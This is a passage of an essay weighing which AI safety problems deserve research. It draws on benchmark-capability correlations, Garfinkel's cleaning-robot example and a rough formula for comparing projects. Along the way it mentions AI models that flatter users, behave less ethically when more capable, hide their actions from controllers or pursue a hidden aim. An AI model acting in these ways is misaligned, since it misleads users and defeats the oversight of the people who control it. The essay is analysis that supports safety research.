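| Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Calibration is compared with accuracy on one test of general knowledge. Ren and colleagues count any correlation below 40% as low. The mathematics scores of two American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%, so by comparison several of these benchmarks look much like tests of general ability. GPQA is on the list because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do.

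Ren and colleagues consider it unreliable to argue that smarter AI will be more moral because cooperation is instrumentally convergent. Their results give this argument little support. More capable models were better at recognising moral considerations, but they behaved less ethically in the games and agreed with users more readily.

### Should researchers ignore what progress will fix?

Ren and colleagues propose that safety researchers concentrate on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve. If a benchmark measures a real safety property and its scores rise with general capability, more capable models will probably have more of that property, and safety researchers may do better to work on something else. By this rule, sycophancy is a better research topic than whether models avoid misconceptions.

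They don't conclude that progress makes AI safer overall. The models that avoid misconceptions best also know most about weapons.

The rule is useful because it replaces guesswork with measurement, but it has several weaknesses. One is that a correlation shows whether two things rise together, not how quickly. The rank correlation between accuracy and overall reliability, calculated from Princeton's 2026 figures for 15 agents, is about 88%, which seems to imply that researchers should leave reliability alone. But reliability rose slowly, and people may be using unreliable agents for years before it is good enough. Ren and colleagues do look at how steeply some safety scores rise, but a researcher who used only the correlation would miss how slowly reliability improves.

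How closely reliability correlates with accuracy also depends on the measure. In the same figures, the correlation is about 90% for the Brier-based predictability score, close to the 95.5% that Ren and colleagues found for the Brier score in 2024, but about 58% for consistency and about 42% for discrimination. These numbers are rough because they cover only 15 agents, but they suggest that some parts of reliability largely improve with accuracy while others need separate work.

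A high correlation might also result from earlier safety work. The companies with the largest models might also spend the most on teaching models to be truthful. Truthfulness would then rise with capability across models, but it might stop rising if the companies cut that spending. The correlation alone therefore can't show that greater capability would fix a problem without safety work.

When an alignment benchmark correlates strongly with capabilities, the fault may lie with the benchmark rather than the topic. Ren and colleagues accept that if dangerous alignment failures persist in capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. That would be a reason to build better tests rather than abandon alignment research. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, since a test that assigned random scores would have a correlation of about zero.

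The figures are also old. The models included Llama 3 and Mixtral, which are far behind today's best, and training methods have changed a lot since. Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking the correlations whenever developers adopt new methods.

### Alignment work that products need anyway

The rule assumes that researchers can separate safety from capabilities. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has described a case where this is difficult. Suppose a company wants a robot that cleans houses as well as a person does, and trains it with a simple reward for removing dust. Nobody would buy the resulting robot, which might throw away valuable objects because they are dusty or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside.

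However well the robot moves, the company can't sell it without solving an alignment problem, which is how to give the robot a goal that includes all the other things its owners care about. Garfinkel saw this as good news, because companies then have a strong financial incentive to do some alignment work and can't make systems very useful without it.

Safety researchers can also speed up capabilities without meaning to. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI proposed debate between AI systems as a safety method, and in their experiments it made image classification more accurate. Training on human preferences, which began partly as alignment research, helped make language models into popular products.

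Garfinkel's point is less reassuring about very capable systems. A method that keeps a cleaning robot from destroying cushions may work well enough to make the robot sellable, but not well enough to control a system that can hide what it is doing. One forum writer compared such a system to a highly competent sociopath, who could be very profitable to employ without caring about anyone.

### Which failures should come first?

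The useful comparison is between particular projects. Roughly,

value of a project = harm from the failure × chance that nobody else fixes it in time × share of the harm the project prevents − harm from its side effects.

Suppose ordinary coding errors will do 1,000 units of harm, but there is a 98% chance that companies will fix them in time without help. A project that would prevent half the harm would reduce expected harm by 10 units. An unreliable hospital tool may do only 100 units of harm, but if there is an 80% chance that nobody else will fix it, an equally effective project would reduce expected harm by 40. Finally, suppose there is a 1% chance that a widely used model has a hidden aim that would do 100,000 units of harm, and a 60% chance that nobody else would deal with it. A project that would prevent a tenth of that harm would reduce expected harm by 60. These figures are invented,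 and fairly small changes to them would reverse the order.

Capability failures should take priority when people already depend on a system whose mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and nobody checks its work before it takes effect. The case is stronger if neither training nor customers are likely to correct the mistakes, as in open-ended work. It is strongest when the fix adds little to what a dangerous system could do, as with teaching an agent to stop when unsure or to ask before deleting a database.

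Alignment failures should come first when a system is already competent at its work and its owners are giving it more authority, especially if ordinary tests would not reveal a wrong aim. They should also come first when a system is safe mainly because it lacks the ability to do harm, since fixing its capability failures would remove that protection.

Sometimes alignment work depends on fixing a capability failure. If a company plans to have AI do its alignment research, it first needs to know that the AI can tell a sound argument from a merely convincing one. It could test this by planting mistakes in safety proposals and counting how many the AI finds. Until the AI finds most of them, improving that skill should come before relying on its research, even for people who think alignment failures are the greater danger.
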